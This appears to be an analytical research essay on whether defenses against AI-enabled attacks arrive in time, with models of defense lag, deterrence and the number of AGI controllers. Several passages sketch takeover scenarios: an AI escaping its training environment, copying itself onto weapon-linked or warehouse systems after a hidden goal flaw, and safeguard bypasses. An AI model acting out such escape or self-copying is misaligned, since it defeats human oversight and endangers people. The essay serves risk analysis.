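Resilience is most useful when attacks are rare enough to allow repairs between them. If attacks and repairs continue at a steady rate, the average number of damaged sites is the number of successful attacks per week multiplied by the number of weeks each repair takes. With one successful attack a week, about ten sites will be out of service at any time if repairs take ten weeks, and about one if they take a week.

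Halving the repair time reduces the damage as much as halving the number of successful attacks. But proliferation makes fast repair harder. Twenty attackers who each succeed once a week would keep about 200 sites out of service if each repair took ten weeks, and a shortage of crews or spare parts would then lengthen the repairs.

Russia has repeatedly struck Ukraine's power system since October 2022. Ukraine has kept much of it running through repairs, imported electricity and planned outages, at great cost. This is strong evidence that a society can endure repeated attacks on its infrastructure. But Ukraine had help from allies outside the war and air defenses to reduce the number of strikes, and a country without either would be in a much worse position.

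Resilient infrastructure offers less protection against a controller who can seize territory. Occupying troops can take over a town's microgrid and food stores, which may even make the town more useful to them. Resilience can prevent a quick surrender by keeping people fed and warm, but it cannot defeat an army. It can therefore only partly answer Kokotajlo's objection that a country with an unhackable power grid could still lose to robots from a larger country's factories.

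### How prepared governments are

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* considers resilience necessary for managing AI risks over the long term, particularly where prevention is difficult. It suggests government preparation for AI-enabled terrorism may be especially important in the coming months. It also warns that preparing for unknown incidents is hard, which qualifies the claim that resilience works against unforeseen weapons. Generators and grain are useful after many kinds of attack, but someone still has to decide how much of each to buy, where to put them and who gets them first.

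Readiness is also difficult to measure from outside. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* examines the preparedness of 24 countries using 22 indicators and public information up to August 2026. Public information can show that a government has an emergency plan or an agency to carry it out, but it is weak evidence that the plan would work. Portugal had two black-start plants, for example, but their first attempts to start failed when the country needed them. Regular full-scale rehearsals would reveal more than documents, but cutting power to a city for practice is expensive and unpopular.

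## Whether defenses arrive in time and reach everyone

Software fixes, air filters and spare generators help only the people who have them when an attack comes. The defense lag is the time from when an attack becomes possible to when the defense against it is in place. It depends on how long a dangerous AI capability takes to spread from its first developer to attackers, and on how long people take to invent, pay for and install the defense.

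If defenders start work as soon as the first developer has the capability, then

L = D − B

where L is the defense lag, D is the time needed to put the defense in place, and B is the time before attackers get the capability. When D is shorter than B, L is negative and the defense is ready first.

### How quickly dangerous capabilities spread

Open-weights models give the best estimate of B, because attackers can use them without safeguards. Epoch AI, a research organization that measures AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It compares models on an index that combines many benchmarks.

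The estimate of four to seven months for cyber tasks comes from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). The lower figure is based on 70 short tasks that each test a particular skill. On these, GLM-5.2, an open model from June, did about as well as the best closed models from February. The higher figure is based on simulated attacks on whole networks, where GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from the previous November. AISI treats the network comparison as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of this kind. AISI also warns that the result does not predict when open models will match the unusually large gains that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 estimate of six to seven months for cyber tasks.

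The lag also depends on the capability. Kimi K3 completed AISI's simulated network attack only about three months after Mythos Preview did. But Woodward and Rogoyski describe a test of 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. The best closed models turned about 20 of them into attacks that could run any code the attacker chose, and Kimi K3 managed none.

Published estimates of how far open models lag may be too low. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones and suggests that the gap is almost twice as large as the public ones show, although the way researchers run open models on private tests may exaggerate the gap. If the same correction applied to Epoch AI's index, the average lag would be closer to eight months.

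An attacker also needs hardware that can run the model. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. Renting hardware is already cheap. AISI calculates that one long attempt at a simulated attack cost about $85 with the closed models it used for comparison, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open model. A funded group might therefore have to wait about half a year for a frontier capability, and someone with a good home computer about a year.

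Neither has to wait if someone steals a closed model or finds a way around its safeguards. B is close to zero for anyone who knows such a bypass. One reportedly led to the US order of June 2026 that made Anthropic switch off its best models.

### How long defenses take

Deployment times vary far more than the spread of AI does:

| Defense | When the count starts | Time needed | Compared with a lead of 4 to 7 months |
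|---|---|---|---|
| Update for a phone or browser | The maker releases the fix | Days to weeks for most users | Much shorter |
| Update across an ordinary company | The maker releases the fix | Two weeks under a good policy; months if staff overlook a machine | Usually shorter |
| Covid-19 vaccine | Scientists published the genome | 326 days to the first authorization; nearly two years until half the world had a first dose | Longer |
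| Vaccine under the 100 Days Mission | Experts recognize a pandemic threat | 100 days until a vaccine is ready for authorization and large-scale production (a goal) | Shorter, but the outbreak has already begun |
| Large grid transformer | The buyer places an order | Roughly two to four years | Several times longer |

The 100 Days Mission, which the vaccine coalition CEPI promotes and the G7 countries backed in 2021, would produce a vaccine in less than a third of the time it took for Covid-19. Most of the time saved would come from work done before an outbreak, such as developing prototype vaccines for whole families of viruses. Even so, ten infections that doubled every week would become about 200,000 in 100 days. If they doubled every three days and nothing slowed them, they would exceed the world's population before day 90. A vaccine that arrives on schedule is therefore useful mainly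 if clean air and protective equipment have already slowed the outbreak. Delivery adds more delay. By the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a Covid-19 vaccine.

Utilities can order spare transformers before anyone attacks, but manufacturers build most large ones for a particular site and have long queues. Suppose attackers get a new capability after six months and a spare transformer takes 30 months to arrive, leaving the grid exposed for 24 months. If the chance of a serious attack were 2 percent a month, the chance of at least one would be about 38 percent. Keeping the capability from attackers for three more months would reduce this only to about 35 percent, while cutting a year from delivery would reduce it to about 22 percent. For slow defenses, faster manufacturing and early orders can do much more than a short delay in releasing a model.

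Software updates are fast enough to benefit from even a short lead, but open-source developers often publish the corrected code before users receive the finished update, and an attacker can study the change to find the flaw. An October 2026 report by Epoch AI describes how GLM-5.3 did this with fixes for the Firefox browser. For six releases, it produced working attacks that needed only one click from the victim and cost roughly $1,000 each. Users are exposed to such attacks until the update arrives. Developers could shorten that period by publishing the code and the update together, but this would reduce the openness that lets outsiders check their work.

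### Is a six-month lead long or short?

Kokotajlo fears that a six-month lead would be decisive, while Davidson thinks it would matter little. Kokotajlo explains in the comments on his post that the stronger AI might think of a strategy the defenders had missed, or sabotage their countermeasures. He also expects that making an AI trustworthy would delay a company by more than three months, so trustworthy AIs would tend to lag behind. Davidson answers that an AI takeover would take years, as would building broad physical infrastructure.

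The equation therefore needs the attacker's preparation time, as in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model. If an attacker needs a time A to prepare after getting the capability, the defense lag becomes

L = D − B − A

If defenders have a six-month lead and their defense takes 30 months to build, an attacker who needs three years to build a robot army will be ready a year after the defense is. An attacker who needs only three months to make a virus will be ready 21 months before it. The danger comes when an attack is quick to prepare and the defense is slow to build, as with an engineered virus released in cities that have not yet improved their ventilation.

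Obedient AGI removes part of Kokotajlo's worry, since a defender's AI would be trustworthy by assumption, though careful controllers might still test their systems for longer than reckless ones. Obedience does not remove another difficulty, which he raised when he challenged Buterin to write an alternative to *AI 2027*. He predicted that the story would stall over who builds the AI advisers that protect leaders from manipulation. In his scenario, nobody has the technical ability to build them until 2028, when the hostile AI is already at work. Defenders cannot start early on a defense that requires the same advanced AI as the attack, so they have only the length of the lead to finish it.

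### Using the time before a capability spreads

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that governments should use the "adaptation buffer", the time before frontier AI capabilities become widely available, to prepare for what attackers will soon be able to do.

Her argument depends on the difference between training the best model and matching a level of capability already reached. Training the best model keeps getting more expensive, so governments can keep track of the few companies able to do it. But once someone has reached a given level, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid, matching it becomes cheaper every year. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium. Inspectors could at first watch a few large facilities, but eventually they would have to watch everyone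 with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She concludes that a permanent attempt to keep dangerous AI from spreading would be invasive and ineffective.

To lengthen the buffer, Toner proposes that developers keep new capabilities private for longer and that researchers forecast dangerous capabilities earlier so preparation can start sooner. A reliable forecast a year ahead would add more time than the measured lag of open models. In 2025 she thought work on defenses should begin because AI was already close to helping novices make known pathogens. The laboratory trial with mid-2025 models found no clear benefit to novices, so her warning may have been early, though it would need to be if the defenses take years to build.

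Her list of things to do with the time includes training for operators of critical infrastructure, plans for recovering from a major cyberattack, stocks of protective equipment, and factories that can quickly expand vaccine production. Much of this needs no advanced AI. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) recommend a similar approach, which they define as reducing the harm expected from a capability that has already spread to a given extent. They think this becomes more important as the number of developers grows, because controlling what each one builds and releases becomes less feasible.

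Toner admits that the buffer may be too short. A new technique could suddenly make models people have already downloaded much better at hacking, leaving no buffer. If several threats arrived within a few years, alongside economic and political turmoil, she would not like humanity's chances.

Recursive self-improvement could also shorten the buffer even if open models stayed equally far behind in capability. AISI estimates that the length of cyber tasks AI can complete doubles every 4.7 months, so a model 4.7 months behind is about one doubling behind. If AI research sped up until each doubling took a month, the same one-doubling gap would last only a month. Transformer factories and safety trials would not speed up by the same amount. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) make this point about institutions, which already take years to understand and respond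 to a new technology. They add that rapid progress could also push governments to act and give them better forecasts. Both effects would help, but neither would cut factory delivery times to a month.

### Who is left behind

Average deployment times don't show that some organizations never deploy the defense. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, call these "trailing-edge organizations". They run old software, have few security staff and struggle with basic tasks such as installing updates. Murphy and Stone cite British government figures showing that only 32 percent of UK businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, 40 percent used two-factor authentication, and 19 percent had given staff any security training in the past year.

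Neglecting security has been a fairly reasonable gamble for many companies. An attack used to require skilled people at most stages, and vulnerable companies far outnumbered them. Suppose an attacker expects to extort $2,000 on average from a small firm. A human team whose time costs $10,000 would lose money on the attempt, but an AI would make a profit if its attempt cost about £65, as a simulated attack reported by Britain's NCSC did. Murphy and Stone also expect AI to bring in attackers without technical skills and to remove clues that investigators rely on, such as reused code and working hours, so fewer attackers would fear arrest.

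The 2017 WannaCry attack shows how much damage slow updating can cause. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but the attack still hit hundreds of thousands of computers and caused more than $4 billion in losses. Victims paid only about $250,000 in ransom, so an attack can do great harm even when there is little profit to be made from its targets.

A large company with a security team can also fall behind on defenses. In March 2017 the credit agency Equifax learned of a critical flaw in software it used. It alerted its staff, who patched the flaw within days but missed one old web application. Attackers got in through it two months later, went unnoticed for 76 days and took records on about 148 million Americans. Auditors had advised Equifax years earlier to install updates automatically and keep a full list of its systems, which might have caught the mistake. AI could do both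 jobs well, but Equifax had not acted on the auditors' advice.

Even a diligent organization may adapt too slowly. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes a critic of open release, Papadatos, who argues that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Wide access to AI still helps defenders who have the staff to use it. The same article reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open model, to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke in. A hospital without such staff would need someone else to run its defenses, perhaps a government service or a shared supplier.

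Woodward and Rogoyski apply the idea of the trailing edge to whole countries. The United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power used for frontier AI, so most other governments depend on models they do not control. After the US order to Anthropic on 12 June 2026, international access to the more widely used of the two models did not return until 1 July, a gap of 19 days, or about an eighth of a five-month buffer. Open models somewhat reduce the risk of losing access, but China could also restrict its companies' future models.

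### Who pays for defense

The organizations that could prevent an attack often suffer only a small part of the harm it causes. When hackers stole Equifax's records, much of the harm fell on people who had never chosen to deal with the company. Many defenses are also public goods, which benefit people whether or not they pay. Suppose a $10 million trial could establish how well germicidal lamps prevent infection, and the answer would be worth $50,000 to each of a thousand cities. Together they would gain $50 million, but no single city would pay for the trial.

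Governments normally solve this problem with taxes. Buterin worries that central funding gives officials and insiders too much control, but he acknowledges in *d/acc* that his own goals make the problem worse. A business can often charge for a service because it controls something customers need, and d/acc tries to avoid such points of control.

One alternative that he helped develop is quadratic funding, which the Gitcoin platform uses. A project's target funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions:

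F = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

The formula sets a project's funding target at $10,000 if a hundred people give $1 each, but at only $100 if one person gives $100. A central pool covers as much of the gap between donations and the target as it can afford. This rewards broad support, but Buterin reports that it quickly becomes a popularity contest in which visible apps receive money and the obscure software they depend on does not.

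In his later proposal, deep funding, jurors compare two projects that contributed to the same result, and competing AI models extend their judgments to thousands of other projects. This could direct money to neglected software more accurately, but it does not raise the money, and donations are unlikely to pay for transformers or ventilation on a national scale.

Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts that people will build defenses in advance. In a comment on Kokotajlo's post, he asks those who expect defensive AI to stay ahead where he can find an AI that talks people out of AI-induced psychosis, and why nobody built it beforehand. He adds that even after Covid-19, governments did not shut down laboratory research that makes viruses more dangerous, let alone invest heavily in fast defenses against the next pandemic.

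Work since 2024 provides a partial answer, mostly in software. DARPA's contest produced tools that repair software automatically before anyone publicly reported a largely autonomous AI cyberattack. In July 2025 Google's AI agent Big Sleep found a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, only attackers had known of the flaw, and developers fixed it before anyone could exploit it. Anthropic and OpenAI have since given selected defenders early access to their models, including OpenAI's model for biology. *d/acc* also reports progress on vaccines whose designs anyone can inspect.

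Much of this work protects the products of companies that can afford it, or uses AI that those companies already sell. Murphy and Stone cite a projection that the world would spend $213 billion on cybersecurity in 2025, but the spending is very uneven. Public funding for biodefense has also been cut in places. In August 2025 the US health department canceled nearly $500 million of projects on mRNA vaccines, the technology behind the first authorized Covid-19 vaccine. Yudkowsky's objection is therefore too broad for major software, but it fits biology and the people and organizations that get defenses last.

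### Liability and a hardware pause

Buterin accepts that the defenses he wants may come too late. In *d/acc*, he says the most compelling criticism of his original essay came from people who expect AGI in about three years and superintelligence three years after that. They argue that speeding up protective technology is not enough on that schedule, and that governments also have to slow down dangerous technology. He proposes two measures for this situation.

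The milder one is liability, which lets people who suffer harm sue for compensation. Buterin would start with users, since they decide what to do with the AI, and could also include the companies that develop it or offer it as a service. More unusually, he suggests that if an AI takes over equipment and uses it to cause a catastrophe, the equipment's owners and operators should be liable. A company with badly protected servers would then have to consider the harm they could do to others if hijacked.

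Suppose better security would cost the company $100,000 a year and prevent an average of $20,000 in losses to itself and $500,000 in losses to outsiders. If the company isn't liable for outsiders' losses, it will save money on average by accepting the risk. Liability would give it a strong reason to pay for the security. This directly addresses the incentive problem that Murphy and Stone describe, without requiring a regulator to guess which defenses will be needed.

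No hospital or small manufacturer could pay the damages from a catastrophe, and liability gives an owner who expects to go bankrupt anyway little reason to spend more on preventing a larger one. Compulsory insurance could help, because insurers would have money at risk and could refuse to cover careless owners. Buterin concedes that liability would not restrain militaries. It would also have little effect on a controller who does not expect to survive the attack. A new law can take years to change what organizations buy, so legislatures would have to pass it long before the danger peaked.

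If liability were not enough, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one to two years. He thinks a year of work in "wartime mode" could be worth a hundred years under complacency. Industrial AI hardware would contain a trusted chip that let it run only with weekly signatures from each of three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The same signatures would authorize every machine, so the bodies could not spare a favored country from a shutdown. Consumer devices would be exempt.

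The pause would help most with defenses that take time to manufacture, test and install. It would help less with those that depend on AI, since defenders would also lose most of their computing power. It would not remove capabilities that had already spread to home computers, and it would make hidden hardware more valuable. If an attacker secretly kept 0.5 percent of the world's computing power running and everyone else lost 90 percent of theirs, the attacker's share would rise to about 5 percent. If everyone else lost 99 percent, it would rise to about a third.

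Such a system would also be expensive to build and enforce. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* points out that nuclear nonproliferation has required decades of diplomacy, continual investment and even military confrontation, although the need for enriched uranium made it somewhat enforceable. Large clusters of AI chips are a comparable bottleneck for frontier systems. But the pause depends on having signature chips in most of the world's industrial hardware before the emergency, so this defense could also arrive too late. Kokotajlo would go further and govern AGI development through international coordination.

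Buterin calls both of his measures temporary stopgaps, because what requires a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in about five years. They are still a substantial concession. A pause would let any one of three international bodies stop most of the world's AI by withholding its signature. None of them could order the machines to do anything, so this is much less than ruling the world, but it is more central power than d/acc was meant to need. If AGI comes as soon as his critics expect, defense alone is probably too slow wherever it depends on construction or on poorly funded organizations. In a two-year pause, utilities could receive some of the transformers they ordered at its start, and many buildings could be fitted with better filters, if someone paid for both.

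## Whether partial defense is enough

Some defenses will arrive late, and some will never reach everyone. Even a well-prepared world would therefore be strong in some fields and weak in others. Its survival would depend on what attackers could achieve through the weak points and on how many tried.

### The single domain theorem

The "single domain theorem" is an argument that partial defense is not enough. If attackers can win in one field, and winning there is enough to take over the world, the defense fails however strong it is elsewhere. The fields might include hacking, persuasion, long-term planning and weapons science. The Irish Republican Army made a similar point, "we have only to be lucky once, you will have to be lucky always", after its bomb failed to kill Margaret Thatcher in 1984.

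The theorem is almost true by definition, because it assumes a field where one victory is enough. The dispute is over whether such a field exists. One hypothetical example is an AI that escapes from its training environment, persuades someone to copy it onto a computer connected to a weapon of mass destruction, fires the weapon, and threatens to fire again unless people obey. This attack requires at least four steps in several fields. If each of four steps had a 50 percent chance of working, the whole attack would work only about 6 percent of the time. An extremely deadly virus is a more plausible example, because the attacker may not need to do anything else once it is spreading.

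A single undefended field is more likely to be enough for destruction than for conquest. A controller who wants to rule has to defeat the survivors and stay in power, while one who wants mass death only has to pass Bostrom's threshold for devastation.

The usual answer to the theorem is the "Swiss cheese" model, in which every layer of defense has holes, but few holes line up through all the layers. If four layers each stop 70 percent of the attacks that reach them, and they fail independently, about 0.8 percent of attacks get past all four.

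Layered defense helps only if the attacker must pass through every layer. Suppose the world has four such layers against hacking but only one against a virus. An attacker who can use either method will choose the virus and succeed 30 percent of the time. Tyre describes this adverse selection. A fifth layer against hacking would not affect this attacker, but a second layer against the virus would cut the success rate to 9 percent.

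Defensive layers also have to fail for different reasons, as DNA screening and air filters do. If a shared flaw let 5 percent of attacks through all four layers, the share of attacks that succeed would rise from 0.8 percent to about 5.8 percent.

Defenders also need time to respond when one layer fails. For example, an AI that runs a logistics network might pass its safety tests despite a hidden flaw in its goals, then copy itself into other systems and break into warehouse controls. An obedient AGI could carry out the same attack on its controller's orders. If the AI spreads slowly and leaves traces, security tools can detect the unusual activity and operators can contain it. These later layers would be much less useful against an attack that was over within an hour.

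Every new kind of weapon gives attackers another way to attack. If AI made ten catastrophic weapons available and the world had a 90 percent chance of containing each, the chance of containing all ten would be 35 percent. The world would need about a 99 percent chance of containing each weapon to have a 90 percent chance of containing them all.

### Whether strong fields make up for weak ones

Buterin claimed on 80,000 Hours that strong defense in one field can make up for weak defense in another. This puzzled one listener, because good defense against hacking does not seem to make up for poor defense against biological weapons, or vice versa. The listener also asked how Buterin could be unsure whether physical warfare favors attack more now than it did a thousand years ago, since nuclear weapons clearly favor attack.

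The objection about nuclear weapons is a good one. Scarce materials and the threat of retaliation, a different kind of deterrence, have limited their use. Neither is a case of defense in one field making up for weak defense in another.

The objection about hacking and biology is right about some attacks but not others. Strength in one kind of defense can make up for weakness in the other when an attacker has to defeat both. Buterin's preconditions include one such case, since an attacker may have to hack a city's biodefenses before a virus can spread. Suppose those defenses stop 90 percent of outbreaks when their computers work and none when they don't. If attackers can disable the computers half the time, the defenses stop 45 percent of outbreaks. If better security cuts the attackers' success rate to 10 percent, the defenses stop 81 percent. Secure software makes up for much of the weakness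 in biodefense here, but even perfect software could not raise the figure above 90 percent.

Buterin also says that fixing cybersecurity would rule out every disaster scenario that depends on hacking. This would be a major gain, but it would not stop an attacker who didn't need to hack anything. Defenses in one field can also come to depend on another field by accident. If a city controls its air filters over the internet, for example, hackers can weaken its biodefense. A simple fan and filter with no network connection avoids this risk.

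Better defense in one field can make another more dangerous. *You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1* gives the example of an imaginary country, Countryland, that builds impenetrable walls against its neighbors. One neighbor, Stateground, has secretly stockpiled contagious biological weapons but has never used them, for fear that the disease would come back across the border. The walls make that much less likely, so Stateground can now attack more safely.

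After the walls go up, Countryland's conflict with Nationplace favors defense by 3 to 1, while its conflict with Stateground might favor offense by 50 to 1. One way to combine the two conflicts into a single measure is to take the geometric mean, which favors offense by about 4 to 1. The essay leaves open which measure is best.

When one attack can be devastating, the worst conflict matters more than the average. If Countryland had eight more conflicts that each favored defense by 3 to 1, the mean for all ten would favor defense by about 1.8 to 1, but Stateground could still destroy Countryland.

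Controllers with AGI could repeat Countryland's mistake. A state that kept filters and vaccines for its own people would have less to fear from releasing a virus. If everyone had the same protection, the virus would be less likely to work.

Some dangers may have no workable defense. An extreme example is vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the structure of space that would destroy everything it reached. If someone could trigger it, the only protection would be to stop them beforehand. Mirror life is a less extreme case where prevention looks much safer than defense. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that it might become clear over the next decade that particular sectors also have to slow down. Such limits would directly address the single domain theorem, but someone would have to enforce them.

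He also finds it very plausible that defense will do reasonably well once technology has matured, but sudden advances during the transition can break old protections and tempt opportunists to attack. The theorem is therefore most worrying during this period, when at least one field is likely to lack a good defense.

### Deterrence by denial

A defense that sometimes fails can still prevent attacks by making people less willing to try. This is deterrence by denial, which discourages an attack by making it likely to fail rather than by threatening punishment. Buterin relies on this idea when he argues that the likelihood of partial failure would deter an AI in a powerful position from attacking, even though a full biological war would still be extremely dangerous.

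A simple calculation, similar to Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's, shows why that position matters. Suppose an attack succeeds with probability s, and the attacker gains G from success and loses L from failure. The attack pays on average if sG is greater than (1 − s)L, which is the same as

s > L / (G + L)

Three attackers might expect the same gain but have very different amounts to lose:

| Attacker | Gain G | Loss L | Attack pays if s is above | Decision if s is 50% |
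|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government in a strong position | 100 | 1,000 | 91% | Does not attack |
| Small group with little to lose | 100 | 50 | 33% | Attacks |
| Person who does not mind dying | 100 | 0 | 0% | Attacks |

A defense that stops half of all attacks deters the government but not the small group. One that stops 70 percent would deter the group too. A person who wants mass death still achieves part of that goal when an attack partly fails.

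The calculation depends on the attacker's expected success rate, which may be wrong. A reader of *The offense-defense balance rarely changes* points out that wars and cyberattacks happen when people misjudge their own security. A government that thought its attack had a 95 percent chance of success would go ahead even if the true chance was 10 percent. An obedient AGI might correct the mistake, but it could also tell a cautious controller that an attack was more likely to work than the controller had thought.

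Partial defense could also push an attacker toward a larger attack. In another version of the example with imaginary countries, Countryland would have to spend three times as much as Nationplace to take half its territory. It would only have to match Nationplace's spending to take all of it, because Nationplace has too few people to defend everywhere. If Nationplace strengthens its defenses only slightly, Countryland may try to take all of its territory. Likewise, a controller who expected a limited strike to fail might try to disable all the defenders at once.

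### The attacker's dilemma

Many attacks depend on secrecy, so defenders can also make them fail by exposing them. Cryptographers often assume either that an adversary will follow the rules or that it will break them in any way it can. Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell studied a "covert adversary" between these two, which will cheat but does not want to get caught. In their model, the deterrence factor ε is the minimum chance of catching an adversary that cheats. If ε is 40 percent and the adversary cheats half the time, defenders catch it at least 20 percent of the time.

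If an attack works unless someone detects it, then s is 1 − ε, and attacking pays only if ε is below G / (G + L). A detection chance above about 9 percent is enough to deter the government in the table, but deterring the small group takes a chance above 67 percent. Even a small chance of detection can therefore deter attackers with a lot to lose.

Detection is also easier when an attack has many steps. The security analyst David Bianco calls this the "attacker's dilemma", because attackers have to get everything right if defenders only need to detect them once. The network attack that AISI simulated has 32 steps. If defenders had an independent 5 percent chance of noticing each step, they would notice the attack about 81 percent of the time. They can still make the attack fail if they act before the last step, but later detection only helps with recovery and punishment.

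Larger operations are usually harder to hide. The security analyst Richard Bejtlich observed in 2009 that people are more likely to notice bigger incidents. Insiders can also expose an operation, as Edward Snowden did with American surveillance programs. If a secret weapons program had 200 staff and each had a 1 percent chance of exposing it in a given year, the chance of exposure would be about 87 percent.

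Obedient AGI weakens this protection. If it replaced all but five of the staff, the chance of exposure would fall to about 5 percent a year. Defenders would have to rely much more on physical signs, such as unusual purchases of chips or electricity.

Defenders can also keep attackers unsure of what will be detected. An attacker who knows exactly which signals defenders watch can avoid producing them. But attackers have to believe the risk of detection is serious, so defenders may need to reveal that they can catch intruders, but not how.

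Herd welcomes this reasoning as an argument that several controllers of AGI could coexist peacefully, but doubts that it applies to superintelligence. The reasoning assumes that defenders can survive an attack, punish whoever launched it, and monitor every place where someone might prepare one. The hidden arms program Herd describes, run by a superintelligence with few human collaborators, would break all three assumptions.

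Hiding assets would also reduce an attacker's possible loss, and new weapons would raise its chance of success. Suppose the government in the table hides enough assets to cut its possible loss from 1,000 to 100. An attack is then worthwhile if its chance of success is above 50 percent, down from 91 percent. If a new weapon also raises the actual chance from 50 to 70 percent, an attack that was once a very bad bet becomes worthwhile.

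Hiding factories would not protect everything a human controller values. A ruler would usually want to stay alive, and may care about a family, a city or a country that cannot move underground. Herd's reply is therefore strongest against controllers who care about very few people. He also leaves open whether AGIs could help their controllers make and enforce an agreement not to build superintelligence.

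### How the number of controllers changes the answer

Deterrence reduces the number of attempts, and other defenses reduce the share that succeed. Whether these defenses are enough depends heavily on the number of controllers. Suppose each controller has a 1 percent chance of attempting a devastating attack in a given year, and one attempt in ten succeeds. Each controller then has a 0.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe that year.

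With n controllers, the chance of 50 years without a successful attack is 0.999 multiplied by itself 50n times. For five controllers this is about 78 percent. For a thousand it is practically zero. The table also shows the results for lower success rates:

| Controllers | Expected attempts in 50 years | 10% succeed | 1% succeed | 0.1% succeed | 0.02% succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 | 78% | 98% | over 99% | over 99% |
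| 100 | 50 | 0.7% | 61% | 95% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 500 | almost none | 0.7% | 61% | 90% |

For a world of a thousand controllers to have a 90 percent chance of getting through the 50 years, only about one attempt in 5,000 (0.02 percent) can succeed. That is extremely hard for any defense to achieve. In the hundred-flaw example, even a defender who found 99 percent of the flaws had a 63 percent chance of leaving one for an equally capable attacker.

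Failed attacks could also do serious harm. If each of the 500 attempts killed a million people even when it failed, about 500 million people would die, or 6 percent of the present world population.

The same invented rates fit fairly well with Herd's forecasts. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* forecasts temporary survival for a handful of controllers, and his comments on *Fear of centralized power vs fear of misaligned AGI* forecast no more than a few years for a hundred. At a 10 percent success rate, the chance of a successful attack reaches 50 percent after about 140 years with five controllers, seven years with a hundred, and eight months with a thousand. This shows why he could be fairly hopeful about five controllers and pessimistic about a hundred without assuming that the additional ones are any worse. The calculation doesn't confirm his numbers, since other rates would give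 very different times.

Herd also thinks a small group could more easily reach a stable agreement. If its members had similar values, they might act together to stop AGI from spreading further, though Buterin wants to avoid that kind of concentrated power.

The calculation assumes that attempts are independent and that the rates never change, and neither is likely to be true. One attack might inspire others, or it might frighten governments into much better defenses. But defenses would have to improve early. With a thousand controllers, there would be about a hundred attempts in the first ten years, and at a 10 percent success rate, at least one would almost certainly succeed.

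Uncertainty about the defenses makes the outlook for a thousand controllers less bleak. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the defenses stop every attack and a 50 percent chance that they let through one in five. The average success rate is still 10 percent, but the chance of surviving 50 years is now about 50 percent, because in half the cases nothing gets through.

Deterrence can make the required level of defense much easier to reach. If it cut each controller's chance of attempting an attack from 1 percent a year to 0.01 percent, a thousand controllers would make about five attempts in 50 years instead of 500. Defenses could then let each attempt have about a 2 percent chance of success and still leave a 90 percent chance of survival. That is a hundred times the chance they could allow without deterrence.

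But this gain depends on deterring almost everyone. Suppose ten of the thousand controllers cannot be deterred by any risk, and each has a 10 percent chance of attempting an attack every year. Even if the other 990 never attack, those ten will make about 50 attempts in 50 years. If each attempt has a 10 percent chance of success, the chance that every attempt fails is below 1 percent. For a 90 percent chance of survival, the defenses would have to keep the success rate down to about 0.2 percent, or the world would have to find those ten before they acted.
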